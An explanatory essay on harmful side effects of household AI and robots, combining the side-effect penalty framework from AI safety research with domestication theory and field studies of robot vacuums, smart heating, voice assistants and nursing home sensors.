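# What counts as a harmful side effect when household AI crosses cultural settings

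## What is a side effect of household AI, and when is it harmful?

A side effect of household AI is a change that a machine causes while doing its task but that isn't part of the task. Household AI includes voice assistants, automated heating, lighting and cameras, robot vacuums, and the general-purpose robots that companies have begun to send into homes. Suppose a robot is told to push a box across a room. It plans its route using a model, an internal description of the room that includes the walls, the box and the box's destination. The shortest path crosses a rug, so the robot pushes the box over it. The robot completes its task but leaves a streak of dirt on the rug, which it can't detect as a problem because its model omits the rug.

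Whether the streak matters depends on the home. One family keeps an old rug by the back door and expects it to get dirty. The streak matters more in a home where somebody prays on the rug, or where the person who will have to scrub it had no say in buying the robot. A maker could try to decide before the robot leaves the factory which changes it should avoid, or build it to find out in each home. To choose between the two, the maker needs to understand how a machine avoids anything and which side effects do harm.

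### Scores and penalties

A robot of this kind picks its actions by comparing scores. The task reward is the part of the score that rises as the robot completes its job. A side-effect penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts when the robot causes a side effect, so that a cleaner route can beat a faster one:

score = task reward − weight × penalty

The penalty term measures the size of the side effect, and the weight sets how many points of task reward each unit of the penalty cancels. Suppose delivering the box earns 100 points and each step subtracts one. The route across the rug takes 10 steps and the route around it takes 16, so their task rewards are 90 and 84. Crossing the rug soils four squares, so the penalty is 4.

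| Weight | Score across the rug | Score around the rug | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 84 | across |
| 1 | 86 | 84 | across |
| 2 | 82 | 84 | around |

At a weight of 1.5, the routes score equally because the penalty for four dirty squares equals the penalty for six extra steps. A household that would rather wait six extra steps than have a dirty rug has, in effect, a weight above 1.5.

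On wall-to-wall carpet the robot has no way around, so a higher weight can only make it abandon the job. If standing still scores zero, the robot does better by leaving the box where it is once the weight exceeds 22.5. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), whose survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* is the source of the box and rug example, describe a variant in which the robot never refuses the job. The designer ranks the task first and sets a "slack", the most task reward the robot may give up to spare its surroundings. In the rug example, the robot stays on the rug with a slack of 5 points and goes around it with a slack of 6. Because the task always comes first, they consider this method unsuitable for side effects that threaten safety.

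If the designer forgot to include rugs in the penalty term, the penalty is zero on both routes, and the robot crosses the rug no matter how heavily the penalty is weighted.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gave the problem its current name and much of its following. It listed avoiding negative side effects among five practical research problems, and its running example was a cleaning robot that has to move a box with a vase in the way. A reward based only on moving the box implicitly gives the vase no value, so the robot will break the vase for even a tiny gain in speed. Nobody can list in advance everything the robot shouldn't damage, so researchers later turned to impact measures, general formulas that penalise change to the world without specifying which changes are bad.

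### Why designers miss side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why a machine enters a home without knowledge of the side effects it will cause. One is that side effects are inherently hard to foresee, so the information never gets into the machine's model. For example, a robot vacuum in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The vacuum was still working by the standard of its assigned task, which was to remove dirt from the floor.

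The survey's second reason is that makers sell machines for use in settings that differ from those where they trained and tested them. In South Korea, a robot vacuum locked onto the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, this problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia.

The third reason is that users' preferences are hard for designers to learn precisely or write down, and these preferences vary between individuals and cultures.

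The hair incident is a weaker example of a cultural clash than it seems, because people who sleep in beds would object just as strongly to a vacuum in their hair. The custom of sleeping on the floor affected how often the vacuum came into contact with hair, but not how people judged the result. Wider testing would have caught the fault, and a maker could correct it once for every home. With the rug, however, two families can disagree about how much the same streak of dirt matters, and a designer can't learn how much weight each would give it by testing in more rooms.

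Some side effects also go unnoticed because the machine still finishes its job, so testers have no failed task to investigate. Good sensors are not enough, because a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall and still have no information that scratches are bad. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects fall between those that people can largely ignore and those that would force a maker to suspend the product. They argue that makers generally test for catastrophes before release and often overlook the less severe effects, which are more frequent. Households also have the most room to differ over effects in this middle range.

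### Household machines in late 2026

Robot vacuums far outnumber humanoid robots. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) compares tens of millions of vacuums shipped with roughly 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional use in 2025. But humanoids have started to clean homes for money. Gatsby, a San Francisco company, opened a service in May 2026 at $150 per apartment. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a second firm in the city, Tau Robotics, began offering cleaning to selected applicants at the end of July for $30 an hour. Tau's robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash, according to *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots to clean* (Broderick, 2026).

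A person at a central location operates each Tau robot with help from AI, and decides when to let it do a task alone. Maxam (2026) writes in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the service has since spread to Los Angeles, where households join a waiting list. Ken Goldberg, a robotics engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC in July that it would be very surprising if such machines did anything close to a useful job. By November a reporter from MIT Technology Review had tried the service twice, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the results. On the first visit the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, and the article describes the robots as thorough but slow. Tau's cofounder said that the robots can already vacuum and mop without human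 help. A pilot still performs the motions for beds and laundry, and the robot copies them. The company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings.

Buyers can also pre-order 1X's NEO robot outright for $20,000, with US deliveries due to start in 2026, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

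The best measure of what these machines do without a human operator comes from Figure, a Californian robot maker. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with no human intervention. On September 17 the company moved on to homes that its robots had never entered. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that it had rented 30 such homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The robots had learned the three tasks (tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed) elsewhere. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Hart gives success rates of 67% for beds and 40% for toys. A model with the same task training, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour,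 completed 9%.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service, lists strict conditions for passing: the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, it got no credit for part of a task, and it failed if a human had to intervene even once for safety. These conditions measure the task, so a robot that folded every towel but scuffed a door frame could still pass. Figure also chose the homes and set out the objects, so the trial tested the robot with unfamiliar rooms and bedding but not with unfamiliar families.

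Forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. The roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he wrote a set of household challenges for humanoids in September 2025, but robots beat the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. At a trade fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, Chinese firms showed robots that work in pairs to make a bed. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, an article for the overseas edition of People's Daily, reports that the industry expects robots for patrolling, fetching and simple tidying to reach ordinary homes in three to five years. In the same article, Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics centre in Shenzhen, says that nobody can train a separate system for every family. Liu was talking about skills, and the point may not extend to a family's rules about its rug, since a machine might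 learn a handful of rules without retraining from scratch.

### Four kinds of side effect

Engineers have studied physical damage more than any other kind of side effect. Examples include the dirty rug, the taps that Tau's robot left dripping, and the items it knocked over. Such damage changes the state of the room, so a robot with adequate sensors can in principle detect it and a designer can count it.

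A machine can also expose information without changing anything in the room. A MarketWatch reporter who hired Tau knew that the robot was streaming its every move to operators a few miles away. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) explains that the company cannot clean without video and keeps the price low in exchange for using the home as a training ground. The recording is therefore part of Tau's purpose, but it is a side effect for the household, which wanted a clean floor. The reporter had agreed to the recording, but a flatmate who walks into view is a bystander, someone affected by a household device who did not choose or configure it.

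Other side effects change relations between people by shifting work or authority from one person to another. 苏 reports that China Mobile's robot dog, on show in Wuzhen, switches on the air conditioning to suit the weather and its owner's habits. In a home of five people, the other four may lose their say over the temperature. Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend, as one remedy for side effects, that users rearrange the home to suit the machine. If that means rolling up a rug before the robot starts, somebody has to do it every time, and it may not be the person who wanted the robot.

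The remaining kind of side effect is a breach of custom or religion. For example, a robot vacuum might finish the bathroom and then drive over a prayer rug. Even if it leaves no visible mark and a sensor comparing the rug before and after detects no difference, a family that keeps the rug clean for worship may regard it as soiled.

One action can have several kinds of side effect at once, as when a remote pilot sees a room that the family closes to strangers. The penalty formula works best for physical damage, because the designer can measure it. For the other three kinds, someone must first tell the machine or its maker that something has happened. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention privacy only near the end of their survey, as a concern that may require redesigning the whole model.

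### Unwanted and harmful

A side effect is unwanted if somebody who notices it would rather it had not happened, and harmful if it leaves somebody worse off in a way that matters. In everyday speech the two are much the same, and the survey's definition, "undesired effects of an agent's actions" beyond the intended ones, depends only on whether the effects are wanted. In practice, an effect can be one without the other. The noise of a vacuum during a phone call is unwanted, but hardly anyone would call it a harm. A guest whose conversation a device records and passes on can be worse off even if they never find out and so never object.

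"Worse off" needs a comparison. The baseline is the state or course of events against which one measures the change, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. Compared with the room an hour ago, a robot that wipes the table and chips a cup has done some damage. Compared with the clumsy teenager who would otherwise have cleared the table, it may have saved two cups. (Formal definitions of harm differ largely over this choice.)

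Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that users may accept a machine as it is once they learn that a side effect is unavoidable. A household's tolerance threshold is the amount of side effect it accepts before it wants the behaviour changed. A high threshold is evidence of what the people who set it will accept, but it is poor evidence about a child, visitor or domestic worker who bears the effect and has no part in the decision.

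What counts as "in a way that matters" depends partly on a household's cultural setting, meaning the customs, religion, roles and institutions within which it lives. A broken arm matters in every home, but the soiled prayer rug matters because of what the people who live there believe and do. Researchers disagree about how much the concept of culture explains in such cases. These differences complicate the designer's formula. Two households may give different weights to a soiled rug, and they may also disagree about whether the rug is soiled, in which case one of them needs a penalty term that the other would not recognise.

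## How does a household make a new technology its own?

Few families write down a rule about dirt on rugs. They discover the rule when a person or machine breaks it, and they may have to argue before they agree on what it is. Media researchers have studied how households settle such questions since around 1990, starting with televisions, telephones and computers. They call the process domestication, because a household fits a new technology into its routines and values much as people tame a wild animal. The household also changes in the process.

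An older line of research treated the spread of technology as a matter of information, in which people hear about a product, weigh its costs and benefits, and decide whether to buy it. According to *Learning to live in a smart home* (Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017), domestication theory arose in response to this view, which assumes that the product never changes and users simply adapt to it. Domestication researchers study what people do with a device after buying it, usually through long interviews and visits. The first British project consisted of case studies of 20 nuclear families, as Haddon recalls in *Roger Silverstone's legacies* (2007).

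### The moral economy of the household

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley (2003), in *Consuming Technologies*, a collection first published in 1992, gave the theory its central idea, the moral economy of the household. This is a household's own scheme of what things are worth, who may use them and what is proper. The household is an economy because its members earn, spend and share, and a moral one because they base those choices on their values, tastes and family history. Goods arrive from the market with a price and a purpose, and the household then revalues them on its own terms.

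Because of this revaluing, we can't derive the penalty formula's weight for a dirty rug from the rug's shop price. If a grandmother wove the rug, her family may refuse to let a machine cross it, even if a replacement would cost $40.

Much of a moral economy consists of household norms, rules of conduct that hold in one home whether or not anyone has stated them. Silverstone and colleagues argue that a moral economy becomes visible to both the family and the researcher when the household faces a challenge such as a new medium. If they are right, a maker who asks a family for its rules before delivery will get an incomplete list, because the family doesn't yet know some of them.

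Silverstone and colleagues also thought that communication technologies challenge a household more than other goods do. A telephone takes up space like a plant, but it also lets strangers call during dinner. They use the term "double articulation" for the way such a device is both an object in the room and a channel to the world outside. Families respond with rules about who may watch, call or play, and when. A voice assistant is also both an object and a channel, and it can control things in the house as well.

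### A voice assistant in four steps

Silverstone and colleagues divide domestication into four processes: appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. A hypothetical household illustrates the effects each could have. A couple live with their teenage daughter and the husband's mother, and a cleaner comes on Fridays. The husband buys a voice assistant.

Appropriation is the device's entry into the home. *The contribution of domestication research to in-home computing and media consumption* (Haddon, 2006) describes how it starts before the purchase, when people imagine a use for the device and may argue over whether to have it. Here the husband chooses the speaker, sets it up under his own account and connects it to the heating. His mother used to turn a dial on the wall, and now she has to ask a machine that he controls. The side effect is a shift in authority, and she would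 notice it before he did. Real homes often start this way. Hargreaves and colleagues followed ten English households through a nine-month smart home trial, and usually one person had pushed to take part, most often a man with some interest in computers.

Objectification means finding a place for the device. According to Haddon, parents have put phones, televisions and computers in shared rooms to keep an eye on their children's use. One smart speaker owner interviewed for *Externalized Domestication* (Brause and Blank, 2020) kept a speaker in the bathroom to catch his "random shower thoughts". The choice of room determines whose speech the microphone can pick up. Brause and Blank's interviewees also mentioned speakers that activated by accident. In the imagined family's kitchen, an accidental activation could record the cleaner, a bystander, while she talks to her doctor on the phone. Unless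 she sees the light come on, nobody in the house may notice.

Incorporation makes the device part of the household's routines. One man told Brause and Blank that his household had said "good night house" every night for about a year. The command switched off lights and amplifiers and turned on the bedroom lights upstairs. If the imagined family adopts the same command, the lights will go out while the daughter is still reading on the sofa, and she will notice at once. Another side effect would take longer to appear. Hargreaves and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, point out that automatic lights give parents fewer chances to teach children not to be wasteful. A sensor would measure only the electricity saved. The parents might notice the effect months later, when their daughter stays with a cousin and leaves every light on.

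In conversion, people bring the device back into public life by displaying it, talking about it and using it to say something about themselves. Haddon reports that some British middle-class households refused satellite dishes because of what the neighbours might conclude: "They'd think we're the type of people who watch TV all day!" Suppose a dinner guest spots the family's speaker and begins to choose her words carefully. The side effect is a more guarded conversation, which the guest notices first. If she mentions it, the family may start unplugging the speaker when visitors come, which also changes its place and routine. The four processes overlap in this way, and Silverstone and colleagues call them "non-discrete".

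A maker that wanted feedback on the speaker would probably survey the husband, since his name is on the account, but he was not the first to notice any of these side effects.

### Beyond one home

The family's rule about visitors came partly from outside the home, because the guest was already uneasy about microphones when she arrived. Researchers in technology studies in Trondheim, Norway, extended the theory to include such influences. Two of them, Merete Lie and Knut Sørensen, argued in the 1990s that researchers should look beyond the home. Haddon reports that a study in their 1996 collection dealt with computer hackers who met in clubs, and that Sørensen later wrote about how Norway as a society domesticated the car. No single family can decide where cars may drive or what a driver owes a pedestrian. The same could become true of household AI. If people in a country come to expect hosts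 to mention a listening device, a host who keeps quiet violates a standard that the household didn't set.

Sørensen also separated three kinds of work that people must do to domesticate a technology: learning what it can do, learning to operate it, and deciding what it means to them. The first matters a good deal for side effects because people can't object to a feature they don't know about, such as the ability of Amazon's speakers to act as an intercom to a speaker in another house.

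Brause and Blank add a fifth process, externalisation, in which networked devices affect one another's domestication, because the original four processes don't account for devices that interact. Of the 12 owners they interviewed in the summer of 2018, nine used their speakers to link rooms, devices or people in different places. One had put a speaker in the house of a friend aged about 89 who often fell, so that she could call him for help. A family that accepted a speaker for its music has to judge it again when someone connects it to the front door lock. Side effects can also start in one household and affect another.

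After submitting their article, Brause and Blank came across a news report about a husband who used smart speakers and connected devices to spy on his wife remotely. As with Tau's video feed, whether the spying was a side effect depended on the person: it served the husband's purpose but was a side effect for his wife.

Most interviewees came through online groups for smart speaker users, and seven of the 12 described themselves as technically proficient. The interviews therefore show that some people use speakers in these ways, but not how many do.

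### Caregivers and sensors in two nursing homes

*Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (Chang and Wang, August 2026) follows all four processes as they happened, drawing on 30 interviews and six months of fieldwork in one urban and one rural nursing home. Both homes were introducing a system of motion detectors, pressure mats, wearable trackers, bed-exit alarms and microphones, meant to prevent falls and watch over residents day and night. The setting differs from a household because the caregivers hadn't chosen the system, and they answered to managers for how they used it.

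During appropriation, caregivers asked whether to trust the system at all. One objected to a microphone in the bathroom. Another had heard that the system gave no false alarms, so she dropped a weighted pillow from various heights to test its fall detection. A third turned off a voice alert because it made a resident uneasy, and worried that someone would ask her about it. Staff also debated the software's risk scores for residents in meetings, and one team decided to leave the software's recommendations out of the care logs.

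Caregivers then adjusted where the devices went and how they looked. When a resident covered a sensor with a scarf, a caregiver moved it to a corner of the ceiling. A woman with dementia thought a sensor's blinking light meant it was broken and kept trying to unplug it, until a caregiver covered the light with frosted tape. Some of these fixes became norms, such as not pointing sensors straight at a bed and getting at least a resident's spoken agreement before installing one. Caregivers also decorated the fall-alert pendants with beads and charms. Managers thought this frivolous, but fewer residents abandoned their pendants.

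The hardest disputes were about time. Day staff cared most about preventing falls and night staff about protecting sleep, and they argued for weeks before agreeing on separate settings for each shift. One caregiver lengthened the gap between motion alerts from 15 minutes to 30 during breakfast and bathing, when staff were in the room anyway. For conversion, caregivers learned to explain the data to families after one family took a log of alerts as proof that staff were missing residents' calls.

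Nearly all of these corrections addressed side effects that the system's designers had either missed or judged differently, and many required only a new setting or a new position. But they also added work. Junior staff in particular kept up manual checks and logs even after the system had become more stable, because they did not trust it to catch every fall.

The study has limitations. Chang and Wang chose domestication theory before they collected any data and sorted their notes into its four phases, so the fit between the theory and the events does not independently support the theory. They found the sites through a company that specialises in the sensors. Several of the 14 homes on the company's list declined to take part, partly over privacy, and homes concerned about privacy are likely to have the strongest objections. Chang and Wang also acknowledge that they did not systematically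 collect the views of residents, who bore most of the side effects.

### Moving thresholds and moving baselines

If domestication theory is roughly right, a household takes weeks or months to work out which side effects it will accept, partly by living with the device, so it has no finished list to give a machine at the start. The day and night shifts could not have named their settings in advance, because neither had yet encountered the other's priorities. A complaint in the first week may fade, and a tolerance that seemed high may drop when a baby arrives or a relative moves in.

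The household changes as well as the device, which makes it harder to choose a baseline for judging harm. Silverstone and colleagues thought that families often changed the home computer far more than it changed their routines. Haddon describes a stronger effect of technology on people, who adjust to a phone or to email until they can't imagine life without it and feel deprived when it is gone. If the internet connection fails, the family that says "good night house" are no worse off than before they had the speaker, since they can walk round and turn off the lights. But compared with last Tuesday, when the speaker worked, the failure is a nuisance, and it may be a danger for the mother, who has stopped climbing the stairs in the dark. A long period without complaints might mean that the family approve of the device, or only that they have come to depend on it.

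Domestication researchers also treat non-use as an outcome that needs explaining, whether someone refuses a device, leaves it in a cupboard or switches off a feature. Sales figures would not show these outcomes. But people refuse technologies for many reasons. Haddon mentions poor single parents for whom a computer was out of reach, and older people whose experience had taught them that some technologies were not for them. Silverstone and Haddon (1996), in *Design and the domestication of information and communication technologies*, looked at four early buyers of CD-i, a multimedia player from Philips. Within six months, two of the four had passed the machine on or abandoned it. The buyers mainly complained that it lacked exciting software and full-motion video, so they were disappointed with how it did its job rather than harmed by a side effect. A company that knows only that a customer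 has stopped using its robot can't tell whether the robot disappointed the customer or caused harm.

### Objections to the theory

Critics say the theory assumes a stable household with a clear boundary. They have some grounds, because early research focused on nuclear families. The criticism about the boundary is less convincing, since in the founding text Silverstone and colleagues describe the line between public and private as "diffuse and shifting", and the home as more or less permeable. Later researchers also studied single parents, teleworkers, retired people and middle-class Chinese families.

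The criticism applies more strongly to the phrase "the household's own values", which suggests a single set of values. Domestication researchers do write about conflict, and Haddon stresses the "politics of the home" behind any rule about who uses what. But his review, which covers a wide range of groups, does not include domestic workers or guests. A cleaner is subject to the family's moral economy but has little say in it, and a theory centred on how the household achieves its own identity has no obvious place for her interests.

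Another criticism is that the theory describes more than it predicts, and gives businesses and governments little they can act on. In reply, Haddon cites research for a British cable operator that wanted to know why managers and professionals were not subscribing. The researchers found that these people had little time for television midweek, and only in periods too short to watch a film. Every package on sale included films. The industry later offered cheaper packages without them, although Haddon does not know whether the research influenced this. Researchers have also used surveys to check interview findings. One survey in five European countries measured how common it was for people to try to control phone calls at home.

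Lacey (2007), in *Home, Work and Everyday Life*, quotes a further defence from Silverstone, who accepted that the peculiar ways of one household might hardly matter in the wider picture. He thought they deserved study because they matter to the people concerned and can affect the formal economy in "unexpected and disruptive" ways. These replies show that the theory can produce useful advice after researchers have studied a group, but they give no way to predict what will happen in a home that nobody has visited. An engineer can use the theory to work out good questions about a robot, such as who chose it, where it goes, whose routine it follows and who else sees it, but not to decide how much weight to give a penalty.

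The last objection is that a household may never fully tame a device if its maker can change its behaviour overnight with a remote update. One reply is that domestication is never complete for any device, as Hargreaves and colleagues say. Faults, new products, children and house moves can all reopen it. Another is that broadcasters changed what was on television every evening, and families coped by making rules about who could watch what.

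Both replies help, but an update can change the device itself after a household has decided how to use it, which a television programme could not do. Makers have long tried to prepare their products for the home before selling them, which Silverstone and Haddon call pre-domestication. Radio manufacturers hid the wires and valves of early sets inside wooden cabinets that matched the furniture. *Preparing for smart voice assistants* applies the same idea to the voices and personalities that manufacturers give to smart speakers, and treats them as an emerging form of power. In the older cases the maker's part ended at the sale, and "design is completed in domestication", as Silverstone and Haddon put it. Remote updates let the maker resume designing after the sale. Suppose a family has agreed to a speaker in the bathroom for dictating reminders, and an update then enables it to listen for coughs.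 The family agreed to a device that couldn't do this, and unless somebody tells them about the update, they won't know there is anything to reconsider.

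## Which side effects do households put up with, and which make them give a device up?

A household's tolerance changes as it lives with a device, so a few researchers have visited the same homes repeatedly over months. They describe robots that broke a mirror and damaged furniture, but report nobody giving up a robot because it broke something. People gave up machines that needed too much preparation, kept failing or disappointed them. They also gave up heating systems that overrode their choices.

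### Robot vacuums in Atlanta and Lausanne

Much of this research concerns the Roomba, a robot vacuum from the American company iRobot. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) reports that an early study by Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo (2006) found that owners did more cleaning, both planned and spontaneous, and cleared obstacles out of the robot's way. Forlizzi later compared the Roomba with a light upright vacuum and found that the robot turned cleaning from one person's job into a concern for the whole household. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) counts 14 households in this research.

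In a larger study, Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households in the Atlanta area, none of which had owned a robotic appliance. Over six months they made 149 home visits, interviewed the adults, and asked them to mark on a floor plan where they expected to run the robot and, later, where they ran it. At first every household marked the whole indoor area. By the sixth month people had learned to run it in one room at a time, and one household that had marked all three floors used it only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen.

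In the first weeks the robots broke a full-sized mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Households forgave these accidents because they thought the robot was still learning its way around. These models could not map a house, so some of the households' patience depended on an improvement that would never come. People adapted to the robots instead, folding up rugs before each run, blocking doorways with toy cars, and putting a book under a lamp so that the robot wouldn't get stuck trying to climb it. Someone cut the tassels off a rug because the robot kept catching on them. An engineer would count the lost tassels as damage if the robot had torn them off, but a penalty on the robot's own actions would not cover the loss because the owner cut them off.

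Before his cleaning robot arrived, one man said he would rather not use it if he had to clear wires off the floor first. He stopped using it after a few runs because he had to pick things up each time. Another household liked how its robot cleaned but gave it up after five months of frequent breakdowns. Only the first case involves a side effect, the chore of preparing the room, because a breakdown is a failure at the task.

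Cleaning roles changed in some of the Atlanta homes. In three, children aged nine to 12 became the robot's main users, and also emptied the bin and changed the filters. They had taught themselves from the manual and knew the procedure better than their parents. Sung and colleagues treat this as a way a robot can improve household relations, but it also transfers work to children, which other families might judge differently.

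Fink and colleagues found much less change when they gave Roombas to nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2011. They visited each home up to five times over six months, and household members logged 634 cleaning tasks in diaries. Women did 75% of the ordinary vacuuming and 67% of the robot runs, while men did 14% and 23%. Men did a larger share with the robot, but the person who had always vacuumed usually ran it too. One mother said that "since my husband never vacuums it's only me using it". Younger children gathered crumbs for the robot and lifted mats out of its way, but only at first.

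The difference between Atlanta and Lausanne may not be due to culture. Only one of the nine Lausanne households was simply Swiss. The others included a Frenchman, an Austrian woman, a German family, a Danish family and a Swedish-American one. The robots were also different models, and a diary of who cleaned what may produce different results from the interviews and checklists that Sung's team used.

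After six months, three of the Lausanne households used the robot vacuum routinely, four used it occasionally and two had stopped. Most of the complaints were not about breakage. The noise annoyed nearly everyone, so people preferred to run the robot while they were out, but some felt uneasy about leaving it unwatched. One woman kept it out of the room where she painted because it disturbed the mood. Another used it only in the kitchen, in case it marked her Persian carpets. Several people objected to having the charging station in the living room. One mother said that a vacuum cleaner beside the dining table, with friends coming over, "looks too much like work!" Some Atlanta households avoided this by keeping the robot out of sight, but then forgot to use it.

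### Work that the machine creates

The chore of clearing the floor is a small example of a problem that Ruth Schwartz Cowan described in *More Work for Mother*, her 1983 history of household technology. In *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices*, Aagaard (2022) summarises Cowan's argument that washing machines and vacuum cleaners intensified housework by raising standards of cleanliness and extending what a housewife was responsible for.

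Similarly, once the robot kept her floors clean and clear, a mother in Sung's study wanted the rest of the house to match, so she did a major clean of all of it. She said the robot had motivated her, and she may well have been glad of the result, but someone who felt obliged to keep up with the robot would be less happy about the same work. None of these studies reports whether a household's total housework rose or fell. In Lausanne, the ordinary vacuum's share of all cleaning tasks fell from 17% before the robot arrived to 8% after six months, but Fink and colleagues suspect that taking part in the study had prompted extra vacuuming at the start.

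Connected devices also create a newer kind of work, which researchers call digital housekeeping: installing devices, programming them, and fixing them when they stop working. Aagaard visited 15 Danish homes once each in autumn 2020 and interviewed 14 men and 12 women. In the 14 homes where a couple lived, the man did most or all of the digital housekeeping, and the men generally described it as fun. One man, John, also used it to help his wife Connie, who has weak joints and a poor memory. He programmed a small cube so that when she shakes it after nine in the evening, the kitchen lights go out, the front door locks and the blind comes down.

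Aagaard is concerned that this work displaces other chores. A man who spends his evenings on the lighting system has less time for the laundry, and his partner may take back chores that the couple used to share. Some couples thought that the devices had reinforced their existing roles, although Aagaard did not measure anyone's hours. But devices can also shift chores to the man. Adam bought a robot vacuum, a robot mower and sensors that notify him when the plants need water. He had never watered the plants before, and now his wife Cecilie never does it unless he tells her to. Several people said that a robot vacuum saved them time but made them tidy more, because it runs often and needs a clear floor.

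The person who sets up the system also gains control over it. In one couple, only John's account could configure the voice assistant, so Connie could not change its settings. As a joke, he had programmed it to call him "Lord and Master". Nadia asked her partner Erik to adjust the lights even though she could have given the command herself. "What I started up, I get to control myself," Erik said. Nadia agreed and did not describe the arrangement as a harm. Several women in the study said they had come to appreciate many of the devices but wouldn't install them if they lived alone. A household that seems highly tolerant of side effects may include one enthusiast and one person who goes along with the devices.

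Some of the men informally tested for this using the "wife acceptance factor". One couple explained it as electronics shop slang for whether customers' wives like a product. They gave a low rating to a router with four antennae that had stood on their television stand. The test roughly measures one side effect, how a device changes the look of a room, but not who controls the device or who has to tidy up for it.

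### Clutter that means something

A robot vacuum that needs a clear floor also puts pressure on people to put away objects they leave lying around. In one Lausanne home, the robot kept bumping into stacks of magazines and newspapers that had been in the living room for more than two years. The owner felt sorry for the robot, put the stacks away, and was pleased to have the space.

Laurel Swan, Alex Taylor and Richard Harper, in "Making place for clutter and other ideas of home" (2008), studied the bowls and drawers where families put odds and ends. They found that these containers hold things whose status nobody has settled. A family can safely leave an object there until they deal with it, or indefinitely, and each family has its own way of doing this.

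Suppose such a bowl contains a key that may fit the shed, a disputed electricity bill, and part of a toy waiting for glue. It looks like mess to a visitor, but it helps the household keep track of unfinished business. A humanoid robot told to tidy the kitchen could hang up the key, file the bill and throw away the piece of plastic. The kitchen would look tidier, but nobody would remember to ring the electricity company. This is an inference from how families in the clutter study used their bowls, since none of them had robots. It matters more for a humanoid than for a robot vacuum, because a humanoid can open drawers and move what is inside.

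### Automatic heating in ten English homes

The Roomba usually affected one room at a time, and people could switch it off. Heating is harder to escape because everyone in a room has to live with the same temperature. Hargreaves and colleagues interviewed ten trial households in Loughborough before installation, soon after it, and again six to nine months later. The equipment came as three separate systems. One controlled individual radiators and included motion detectors and door and window sensors, another monitored electricity use and switched appliances on and off, and the third let people control the heating from a phone.

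By the end, three households had domesticated the technology successfully. They still complained, mainly that it was fiddly and that the systems did not work together. Sally had ignored the equipment while the controls were on her husband's computer, but became an active user once she had an app on her own phone. When the heating control had a minor fault, she said the family were "a bit lost without it". Another woman in this group, Ingrid, was thinking of adding more devices. Her mother, who already struggled with the television, joked that "it will be the whole house we can't use". None of the three households had much interest in the advanced functions, and they used little beyond heating schedules and remote monitoring.

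Five households were at risk of giving the system up. They set heating schedules for each room or worked the radiators by hand, and found the other features too complicated to be worth the effort. Marion, a retired homemaker, said the system had nearly gone in the bin before she decided "I'm not going to be beaten by technology". Hargreaves and colleagues acknowledge that some of these households might have given up if they hadn't been taking part in a trial.

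The remaining two households rejected the system. In one, Louise changed a setting by hand, then her husband Henry went online and changed it again, and neither knew what the other had done. They argued and eventually abandoned the equipment. "You know, who's in charge?" Louise asked. In the other, Sarah, aged 71, took part on her own. She objected that the system overrode her judgement about what was best to do. So a loss of control can be enough to make someone give up a device, even when no one else in the household has gained control.

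The trial also revealed side effects that few designers would think to penalise. The radiator valves made small noises as they adjusted themselves, which irritated people and added to a feeling of being watched. Several participants began to see their computers, phones or boilers as too old and needing replacement. Jason, a software developer, used to set the heating and leave it alone until the clocks changed. Now he kept tweaking it, and he worried that an experiment gone wrong would cause "everyone grief".

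### Small acts of resistance

Most of these people worked a radiator by hand, let a schedule lapse or left a robot on its charger without formally deciding to refuse anything. Goulden and Cameron (2025), in *The role of mundane resistance in the spectacular failure of the smart home*, studied six families with smart home technology over two years and call this behaviour "mundane resistance". In their account, the device loses its functions, and sometimes its place in the home, through the everyday dealings of several family members, each acting on the household's sense of what is proper, rather than through one user's decision to reject it.

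In a small example from Aagaard, Oliver fitted his bathroom with motion-activated lights. His partner Anna found them too slow, so she kept using the wall switch. Once she had switched the lights off there, the sensor could no longer turn them on until Oliver flipped the switch back. Anna was correcting the system each time she used the switch, but it had no way to adjust in response. Another couple, Tina and Martin, found a better solution. Tina disliked giving voice commands, so Martin put a button on the dining table to control the music.

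Goulden and Cameron also connect this resistance to the industry's troubles. Ten years after Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa, they write, the semi-automated home full of sensors has not arrived, losses are mounting, and large technology companies have partly or fully retreated from the idea. But a study of six families can't show why an industry is losing money, and companies might retreat from products that people like but won't pay much for. Separate devices have also spread widely, even though the semi-automated home has not arrived. In 2019, 23% of Denmark's population used some smart home technology, against 10% in Europe as a whole, according to Danish government statistics that Aagaard cites.

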